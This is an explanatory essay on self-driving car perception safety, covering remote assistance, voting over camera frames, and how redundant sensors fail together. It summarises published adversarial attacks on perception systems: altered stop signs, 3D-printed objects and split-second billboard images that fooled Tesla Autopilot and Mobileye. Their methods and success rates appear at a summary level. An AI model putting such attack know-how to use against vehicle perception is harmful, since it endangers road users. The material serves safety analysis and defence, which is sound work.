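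Koopman adds that retraining doesn't always work. He cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymos to stop for its buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, so engineers can't easily tell which new examples would correct a fault. That may explain some failures, but Waymo traced the original school-bus fault to a specific change in prediction. A shortage of pictures of school buses wouldn't explain why the behaviour appeared only after that change.

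Part of the argument is also true by definition, because he holds that any mistake by a self-driving car means it has met an edge case, unless the equipment is defective. The school-bus failures were edge cases by that definition, but an engineer can't tell from the label whether the remedy is more data, a different priority rule or a better-trained remote assistant.

Koopman reports that defenders of robotaxis usually reply that nobody was hurt, that the cars keep improving, or that they save lives. He grants that these replies may have some merit. The first is the weakest, because a car that drives past children without hitting one may have been lucky, and a collision becomes more likely as the number of encounters grows. The falling crash rate gives the second some support, but the freeway incidents in November show that a particular failure can return while the average improves.

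The third reply, the argument from averages, partly answers Koopman's objection. A crash rate measured over 100 million miles already includes the rare situations the cars met. If those situations often led to injuries, the rate would be higher. The rate is less informative about deaths, which are so rare among human drivers that a fleet must drive far more miles to demonstrate an improvement. It also excludes situations the fleet hasn't yet met, such as an earthquake that confuses hundreds of cars at once.

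Koopman would tolerate some missed edge cases if the remaining risk were acceptable, but he thinks developers are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all. Someone who accepts Waymo's pedestrian comparison could answer that the remaining risk is already lower than the risk from human drivers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether being safer than the average human driver is enough when some of the remaining failures are predictable and shared by every car.

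In the meantime, Koopman regards remote assistants as essential to safety. For remote assistance to work, the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the situation, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and give the right answer. In Austin the car did request help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. In a city-wide power cut, hundreds of cars might request help at once, and a company with enough assistants for an ordinary day may not have enough to respond to them all.

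## Altered stop signs seen from a moving car

A car travelling at 15 m/s covers the last 50 metres before a stop sign in 3.3 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records 100 frames. If the software misreads a few of them, the correct readings from the rest should outweigh the errors. In 2017 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether this protects a car from an adversarial example, which here means a sign that someone has altered so that the software misreads it. The dispute also matters outside security, because it tested whether using many frames can correct a classifier's error on a single frame.

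### Driving towards a printed sign

Earlier experiments had shown that a slightly altered picture could still fool a classifier when printed and photographed with a phone. But the phone was close to the print, while a car's camera captures a sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes would make most alterations ineffective.

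The researchers printed 100 photographs of stop signs on A4 paper, each in its original form and in three altered versions, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. An A4 sheet is much smaller than a stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the original signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%. The alteration had almost no effect at that distance, but YOLO was already missing most of the original signs, so there were few detections for the alteration to prevent.

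Another alteration, designed to fool a classifier, became more effective as distance increased. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the originals. The comparison used only 30 signs, but it fits the researchers' view that an alteration works best at one distance.

Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames a second. The detector rarely misidentified an altered sign. On one drive it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and the researchers attributed those two errors to low resolution and YOLO's ordinary error rate. They concluded that a rolling majority vote over the frames would be enough to identify the sign.

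The frames in such a vote have to cover a long enough stretch of road. At two frames a second, five frames span two seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres and its view of the sign changes considerably. At 30 frames a second, the same five frames span less than 2 metres, and an alteration that causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in all five. The experiment also used only alterations that were not designed to work across changing views. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make one that worked under most viewing conditions.

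### Stickers that work from many distances

A second group soon did, at least for classifiers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed their alterations using images of signs from many distances and angles, so that one pattern would work on all of them. Some alterations were posters covering the whole sign, and others were black and white stickers resembling graffiti. The researchers had full access to the classifiers they wanted to fool.

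In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. A classifier trained on American signs read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs with the poster, all 15 with one set of stickers, and 10 of the 15 with a second set, which spelled out words.

The five exceptions were all within 10 feet (3 metres) of the sign. The classifier reported a yield sign in one and, correctly, a stop sign in the other four. From 15 feet outwards it was always wrong, which a misreading rate of 67% doesn't show. With the delay and braking used in earlier examples, a car needs about 4 metres to stop even at 5 m/s (18 km/h), so the correct readings would have come too late.

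The researchers filmed each sign from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign by hand and gave it to the classifier. The classifier read an unaltered sign correctly in every frame, but misread the sign with the poster in 100% of frames and the one with stickers in 84.8%. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, misread a stickered sign in 87.5% of frames.

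Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to classify a sign by a vote over several frames, as their opponents had proposed. But voting increases the error rate in any scene where most frames are wrong, as they were here. At a per-frame error rate of 84.8%, a five-frame majority would be wrong 97% of the time if the errors were otherwise independent.

### A classifier given cropped signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected to the cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), because a car's detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the other group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph from that group's paper. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, though both had more trouble with small, distant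 signs. The researchers published no detection rates for the videos because they considered the result too obvious to need statistics.

They gave several reasons why hand-cropping might have made the classifiers easier to fool. Cropping closely around a sign and resizing the image to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. The classifiers also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A detector rarely draws its box exactly around an object, so to fool one, an alteration has to work even when the sign is off-centre in the box.

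The objection was sound, but the test covered only signs designed to fool two particular classifiers. The failure of those signs to fool YOLO doesn't show that a sign designed for YOLO would also fail. Lu and colleagues accepted this and claimed only that nobody had yet produced such a sign.

Eykholt and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment with imprecise cropping, which varied at random but kept most of the sign in view. The classifier trained on American signs still gave a wrong label 90% of the time, and the other classifier was wrong every time. They gave the specific wrong label the researchers wanted less often than before, 70% and 60% of the time respectively.

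The sceptics themselves helped settle the question about detectors within months. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster RCNN, including some on physical objects, although the alterations had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which extended the method of Eykholt and colleagues, confirmed that the original alterations were too weak to fool detectors. Stronger versions could make a detector overlook a real stop sign or report one that didn't exist.

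### How an error can stay the same from every side

In their reply, Lu and colleagues also questioned why a network's errors would be arranged so that an alteration works from every distance and angle. A classifier that does well on ordinary test images can't have many errors among them, so they pictured its failure regions as small bubbles or thin tubes. An alteration that works from every view would need a sheet of errors, extending in every direction in which the view can change. They thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the changes of view.

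Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found strong evidence that such sheets exist. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface patterns and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it in ten. Without the alterations, it recognised both objects every time.

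The researchers chose "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the result didn't depend on finding a label that the object already resembled. In a larger test on a computer, they altered 1,000 images and applied 1,000 random changes of size, angle, position and brightness to each. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. The alteration had to be more visible to work across a wider range of views.

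One explanation, which Lu and colleagues considered but doubted, is that training teaches a network to give the same answer for different views of an object. That is what we want when the answer is right. But the same stability can carry a wrong answer from view to view, and the network then repeats its mistake throughout an approach. (This is also why an unusual but unaltered object can produce a long run of errors.)

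We can calculate how much a vote loses. Let *p* be the average error rate per frame, and let *q* be the error rate for a particular sign, which varies between signs. If frames of the same sign are otherwise independent, the correlation between the errors in any two of them is

ρ = Var(*q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

and for the purpose of averaging, *n* frames are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If every sign is equally difficult, ρ is zero and 100 frames are worth 100. Suppose instead that one sign in 100 is altered and misread in 84.8% of frames, while the software reads all the others perfectly. The average error rate is still only 0.85%, but ρ is also about 0.85, so 100 frames are worth 1.2 independent ones. Using 1,000 frames would add practically nothing.

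*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects across frames makes a car's perception harder to fool, but that carefully designed alterations still fool it.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes far less skill than altering it to fool a detector. Signs also blow over in the wind, and *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows a detector misreading stop signs with ordinary graffiti or stickers. A car has to cope with missing, covered and misread signs anyway, such as by watching for crossing traffic. The experiments with altered signs are therefore only weak evidence that attacks will be common, but they are good evidence that one wrong frame may be followed by more.

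### Commercial cars that remember a sign

Most of this research used software that anyone could download. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how general such results are. They described the tests in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

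The researchers reproduced three published ways of hiding a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They designed each alteration against two public detectors, because the carmakers' software is secret. Then they drove each car towards stop signs, 25 mph speed limit signs or both, depending on which signs it could recognise. They tested 30 combinations, with three runs of each.

The car recognised the sign in every run in 28 of the 30 cases and failed in every run in the other two. The alterations therefore had a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the tests were mostly on academic models. Both successful alterations involved stop signs and the same car, and none of the alterations hid a speed limit sign from that car.

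With only three runs, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and three failures with a rate as low as 37%. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) for safety, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph (48 km/h) it would take less than four seconds, giving a car far fewer chances to detect the sign.

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was helping the cars. To test this, they showed a stationary car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, and cleared a stop sign or displayed a new speed limit only when they passed that place. By comparison, trackers typically keep a lost object for at most three seconds.

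With such a memory, the relevant unit is the encounter instead of the frame. To hide a sign, an alteration has to work at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose an approach contains *m* such moments, and an alteration works at each with probability *x*. If the moments are independent, the probabilities of success for the whole approach are

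hidden sign: *xᵐ*

false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*

For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding a sign succeeds in 3% of approaches and creating a false one succeeds in 97%, although each works at half of the individual moments.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements on public detectors. The alteration by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It almost always worked beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with a memory would therefore nearly always recognise the sign at that closer range. The alteration's calculated success rate over whole approaches was 6.6%. Another method's success rate fell less steeply, from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% of approaches.

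These calculations assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But if a pattern either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, a 50% success rate at each moment remains 50% for the whole approach, not 3%. The road tests looked more like this, since each combination gave the same result in all three runs. The formulas therefore probably overstate how well memory protects a car from an error that persists across views.

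Memory also can't explain all the results. The car without this memory recognised the stop sign in every run, while two of the alterations fooled a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor. A difference between the carmakers' detectors and the public ones could account for much of the gap.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary errors. If a detector has a 50% chance of missing a sign at each of five independent moments, a car that remembers earlier detections still recognises the sign in 97% of encounters. But a 1% chance of a false alarm at each moment affects almost 5% of encounters, and the car may not drop the false sign until it has passed the supposed position. If the software misreads one sign as another, the outcome depends on whether it keeps its first reading, taken from farthest away, or its latest, taken from closest.

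### Signs that appear for a fraction of a second

A car that acts on a single sighting is easily misled by an image that appears only briefly. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this on a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. They inserted a few frames of a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, stopped in the road, and the Mobileye gave false notifications.

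According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye. On their web page for the paper, however, Nassi and colleagues write that the Tesla stopped for a sign that lasted 125 milliseconds, also an eighth of a second. The Tesla may have reacted to the shorter sign only sometimes, but neither account explains the difference.

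At 30 frames a second, a false sign shown for an eighth of a second appears in at most four frames, and one shown for 0.42 seconds appears in at most 13, though the tested systems may have used other frame rates. One defence is to require more frames before acting. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* suggested ignoring anything that lasts less than two frames or 5 milliseconds, but that would have stopped neither sign. At 30 frames a second, a system would have to require five consecutive frames to ignore the shorter sign and 14 to ignore both.

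As with a tracker's threshold for creating an object, the cost is a slower reaction to real objects, especially if the detector sometimes misses them. Let *d* be the probability that it finds a real object in a given frame. If misses are independent, the average wait for *k* detections in a row is

(1 − *dᵏ*)/(*dᵏ*(1 − *d*)) frames

The table shows the result for a detector that finds the object in 90% of frames.

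| Detections required in a row | False signs ignored | Average wait for a real object | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.04 seconds | 0.6 metres |
| 5 | 0.125 seconds | 0.23 seconds | 3.5 metres |
| 14 | Both | 1.1 seconds | 17 metres |

Fourteen frames last less than half a second, but the average wait is more than twice as long because every miss restarts the count. Developers can't eliminate this wait, but they can shorten it by accepting any 14 detections in the last 20 frames. The average wait then falls to about half a second, or 8 metres. This rule still rejects both false signs, provided there are no other false alarms in those 20 frames.

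Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the object. For a speed limit sign, half a second hardly matters. But another reader of Schneier on Security objected that rain, blur or another vehicle may leave a pedestrian visible in only a frame or two, and that ignoring those frames could waste the only early warning. Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking involved the same trade-off.

The car's response can also depend on how many times it has detected the object. Suppose it starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s², after five detections and brakes hard only after 14. The car is then already slowing before it brakes hard for a real object. If the object vanishes before the 14th detection, the car has lost about 0.6 m/s (2 km/h), which the driver behind would barely notice. A wrong notification on a screen does less harm than unnecessary gentle braking, so a device like the Mobileye can reasonably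 react to shorter sightings than a system that controls the brakes.

Checking more frames doesn't help against a false sign that stays in view. An advertisement could show a stop sign for ten seconds, and a pattern that fools the detector from every angle lasts for the whole approach. Nassi and colleagues therefore proposed GhostBusters, software that uses four small networks to check whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings look real. They report a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives in their own tests. The check doesn't require seeing the object for longer, but all four networks use the same camera image, so a poor image could cause errors in all four at once.

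## Redundant sensors and test mileage when errors are correlated

A car can depend less on any one image by carrying separate sensing systems, for example one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail at once is the product of two small probabilities. Researchers at Mobileye proposed using this product to reduce the driving needed to show that a car is safe.

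### Testing each system separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) sets a target of at most one accident that is the self-driving car's fault per 10⁹ hours of driving. Showing directly that dangerous perception errors are this rare would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, which is as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that engineers develop independently, using different technologies. Each one judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and brakes for a nonexistent danger only if at least two report it. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of a dangerous mistake is at most 6*p*², because there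 are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With *p* at 10⁻⁵ an hour, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, which meets the target. They conclude that testing each subsystem separately takes on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, makes the same argument for two systems. He multiplies two failure rates of one in 10⁴ hours to get one joint failure in 10⁸ hours, and estimates that 100 test cars could demonstrate the separate rates in a few months. Directly demonstrating a rate of even one failure in 10⁷ hours would take at least ten million hours, or 300 million miles at 30 mph. Weast's own figure of 30 billion miles is a hundred times too high. Engineers would also have to repeat this driving after every software update.

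The multiplication counts two failures in the same hour as a joint failure, even if they happen minutes apart. If each failure lasts one second and the systems are independent, two failures would overlap about once in 2 × 10¹¹ hours. The method therefore overestimates how often the systems fail together, but only if their failures are independent.

### What a correlation of 0.01 does

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow two subsystems to make the same mistake together up to *c* times as often as they would if their errors were independent, which raises the bound to 6*cp*². With *p* at 10⁻⁵, the system meets the target only if *c* is at most about 1.7.

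We can also express the dependence as a correlation. For two systems with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their errors,

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10⁻⁴ and the correlation *r* at 0.01, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁶. Even this small correlation makes the systems fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. When the first system fails, the second also fails about one time in 100, instead of one in 10,000.

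The table applies the formula to Weast's example, in which each system alone fails once in 10,000 hours.

| Correlation | Joint failures an hour | Mean time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 hours |

The second system is still well worth having at a correlation of 0.01, because it makes a complete failure 100 times rarer. A million hours between complete failures is also 20 times Weast's figure for human drivers, who have one injury accident in 50,000 hours. But his goal is ten million hours, which requires a correlation below 0.0009.

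Testing each system separately can't show which row of the table applies. In 30,000 hours of driving, each system would fail about three times. The expected number of joint failures would be 0.03 if the correlation were 0.01 and 0.0003 if the failures were independent, so testers would almost certainly see none in either case.

### The Wuppertal analysis

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate how much redundancy could reduce the test data needed. They start from the 2019 death rate on German roads, four per billion kilometres. They want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer, and allow perception errors to cause between a tenth and a half of the remaining deaths.

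Even with the most favourable assumptions, a direct test would require 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. With two systems whose errors are independent, 52 million frames would be enough. If the errors had a correlation of 0.01, the test would require 37 billion frames, about 700 times as many.

Multiplying the sensors' error rates is justified only if the correlation between their errors is shown to be low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

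They then trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and animals. The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the networks different structures or starting weights hardly changed the correlation. Training them on separate data helped more, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. They could reduce it further by penalising shared errors during training, but strong penalties made the networks much less accurate.

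Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation between their errors the most. When five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their errors had an average correlation of 0.24. All five were wrong on the same digit about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

These networks were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of images, so their errors may have little in common with the rare failures of a good driving system. Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the experiments show that developing two networks separately doesn't make their errors independent.

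### Why separate systems fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled what happens when several teams write programs for the same task. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others.

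Let *q* be the probability that a separately developed program fails on a particular input. Two such programs both fail on that input with probability *q*². As with repeated failures at the Mountain View divider, averaging over all inputs gives

E[*q*²] = *p*² + Var(*q*)

where *p* is the average of *q*. Joint failures are as rare as multiplication predicts only if every input is equally difficult.

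Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, as when a car faces a low sun, and each system fails on 1% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each system's overall failure rate is then 10⁻⁴. If the systems fail independently on hard inputs, both fail on 10⁻⁴ of them, or 10⁻⁶ of all inputs, the same rate as in the example with a correlation of 0.01. Their failures are correlated in this way even if the two systems share no code, training data or sensors.

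In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Ganssle recounts on his blog that 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program then went through a million tests. Many of the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption for that task, with many caveats.

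Testing and debugging redundant programs makes each one more reliable but may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If engineers test a camera system and a lidar system on the same drives, they will tend to fix the problems those drives reveal in both systems. The remaining failures may be the ones that neither team thought to look for.

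In the model, the same inputs are hard for every system. If the inputs that are hard for one sensor differ from those that are hard for another, we replace the variance with the covariance between their difficulties, which can be zero or negative. If it is negative, the two sensors fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. We would need measurements to know whether real sensors behave this way.

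### Camera and lidar errors on the same objects

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect different sensors to make different mistakes. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, for example, while irrelevant metal objects affect radar more than cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report particles in the air as objects. This is plausible for some failures, but lidar can also miss real cars in fog.

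Some evidence suggests that sensors complement each other. In *VaLID* (2024), a lidar detector found many objects but raised many false alarms. Camera detectors missed more objects but found some that the lidar detector did not.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide enough data to calculate the correlation. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes recordings and recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 annotated objects. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts.

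| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Adding the camera to the lidar reduces the share of missed objects from 39.8% to 31.2%. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the share would fall to 21.3%. Part of the correlation comes from distance, because both detectors miss faraway objects more often. But the correlation remains within each distance band, so distance isn't the only cause.

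The miss rates are high partly because the test counts every annotated object, including distant ones and ones mostly hidden behind other objects. An object also counts as missed if the detector finds it but places it too far from its true position. Cao and colleagues didn't test radar or separate the results by weather, and other detectors would give different percentages.

Within 10 metres, the two detectors miss the same object 1.8 times as often as independence predicts. This ratio depends heavily on the error rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target allows. If a correlation of 0.16 persisted when each system failed once in 100,000 trials, joint failures would be about 16,000 times as common as independence predicts. We don't know that it would persist, since the rare failures of a complete system may have different causes from ordinary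 misses, but these measurements give no reason to assume that it disappears.

Radar differs more from a camera than lidar does, but it helps only if it detects the object. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar in the nuScenes recordings missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians. Even if the two sensors' errors were fully independent, adding such a radar to a camera would detect only 22% of the pedestrians the camera missed. *TransCAR* attributes the radar's misses to its coarse resolution, narrow vertical field of view and low position on the car, so a better or higher-mounted radar could detect more.

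Objects and equipment can also cause shared failures. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes an earlier hazard analysis that identified reflective and transparent objects as problems for both cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists timing faults, in which a late or wrong timestamp disrupts the combination of sensor readings. The car may then combine readings from different moments even if each sensor is working correctly.

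Redundant sensors can be useful even if their errors are not perfectly independent. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*, show that road tests are feasible for sensors combined by majority vote, provided their errors are only weakly dependent. This is compatible with the Wuppertal calculation. It is still unclear whether the dependence in a real car is weak enough, and for which failures.

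### How much a drive without failures shows

A developer can test the complete car and count its failures instead of multiplying the separate rates. Suppose the car completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So with 95% confidence, the failure probability is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

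American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death to show it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. Gottschalk and colleagues cite *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock similarly found that valid evidence of better-than-human driving takes hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres.

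Large robotaxi fleets can now cover such distances, but only after the public has accepted the risk. Popov and colleagues consider relying on safe mileage alone impractical before mass deployment, because it is expensive and could endanger other people. A developer therefore needs another reason for confidence before the fleet starts driving.

Counting frames instead of miles can make a short test seem like strong evidence, because a car collects so many frames. If the software gets all 108,000 frames in an hour right and we treat them as independent, the upper bound on its per-frame error rate is 0.003%.

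But successive frames aren't independent trials. Divide the hour into 360 clips of 300 frames, each ten seconds long, and suppose that errors within a clip have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for votes over frames of a stop sign, each clip is worth

300/(1 + 299 × 0.5) = 1.99 independent frames

The whole hour is then worth about 718 independent frames, and the bound rises to 0.42%, roughly 150 times higher.

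We can check this by counting clips. The correlation is about 0.5 if a few clips have half their frames wrong and the rest have none. By the rule of three, after 360 clips with no errors, at most 0.83% of clips are likely to be bad. Half the frames in those clips are wrong, so at most about 0.42% of all frames are likely to be wrong, as before. Doubling the frame rate would add practically no evidence.

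Even 718 may be too high, because neighbouring clips share the same road, weather and light. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after a car has driven 10 metres. At 15 m/s, an hour of driving would then count as 5,400 independent frames. This assumption may be reasonable on a varied city street, but fog can keep frames correlated for kilometres.

### Hard scenes, simulation and separate conditions

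Developers can save test time by concentrating on difficult scenes. In the earlier example, the two systems failed together on one input in a million, and all of those inputs were among the hardest 1%. Demonstrating that rate on ordinary drives takes three million independent trials. On the hard inputs alone, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000, so 30,000 trials are enough.

The developer can achieve this hundredfold saving only if they know which inputs are hard. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles Using Phenomenological Sensor Models* (2020) notes that finding all the relevant scenarios remains unsolved. Gottschalk and colleagues do not assume that frames without an obvious hazard are safe to leave out. They cite the NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash as evidence that a fatal accident can begin in a situation that people consider harmless.

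Simulation can supply far more hard scenes than recorded driving, including dangerous ones. But Gottschalk and colleagues point out that the simulated world has a limited number of objects and less variety than real roads. Simulation can also be misleading about joint failures. If engineers program camera errors and lidar errors separately, the simulated errors will be independent because of that choice. To be useful for measuring joint failures, a simulator has to start with the common cause, such as fog or an unusual object, and work out its effect on both sensors.

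Another way to save money is to avoid labelling. Berk (2018) describes a statistical method that estimates each sensor's error rate from the readings of redundant sensors, without an independent record of what was really there. It leaves dependence between perception errors to future research. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of method on Waymo data in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. Their estimates were close in some cases but weren't robust to changes in the method's settings. An object that every sensor misses is particularly hard to detect this way, because the sensors agree.

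If a car has three sensors and two of them miss the same pedestrian, the third may still detect the pedestrian. In *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* (2020), Koopman argues that developers should record such joint failures as evidence against independence, even if the car drove perfectly. He also wants them to record how often and for how long the tracker fills in missing detections, because long gaps would show that misses come in clusters. These events are much more common than crashes, so a test of reasonable length can measure them. They don't prove how often all three sensors fail together, but they can show early on that multiplying the sensors' miss rates is wrong.

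Such records are most useful when developers count encounters and keep conditions separate. If a car detects the obstacle in time in all of 3,000 independent encounters in fog, then by the rule of three its failure rate in fog is below 0.1% per encounter with 95% confidence, however many frames the camera recorded. If only 1% of ordinary encounters happen in fog, a developer who doesn't seek it out needs about 300,000 encounters to get 3,000 in fog. A report that gives only the total doesn't show whether any of them took place in fog.
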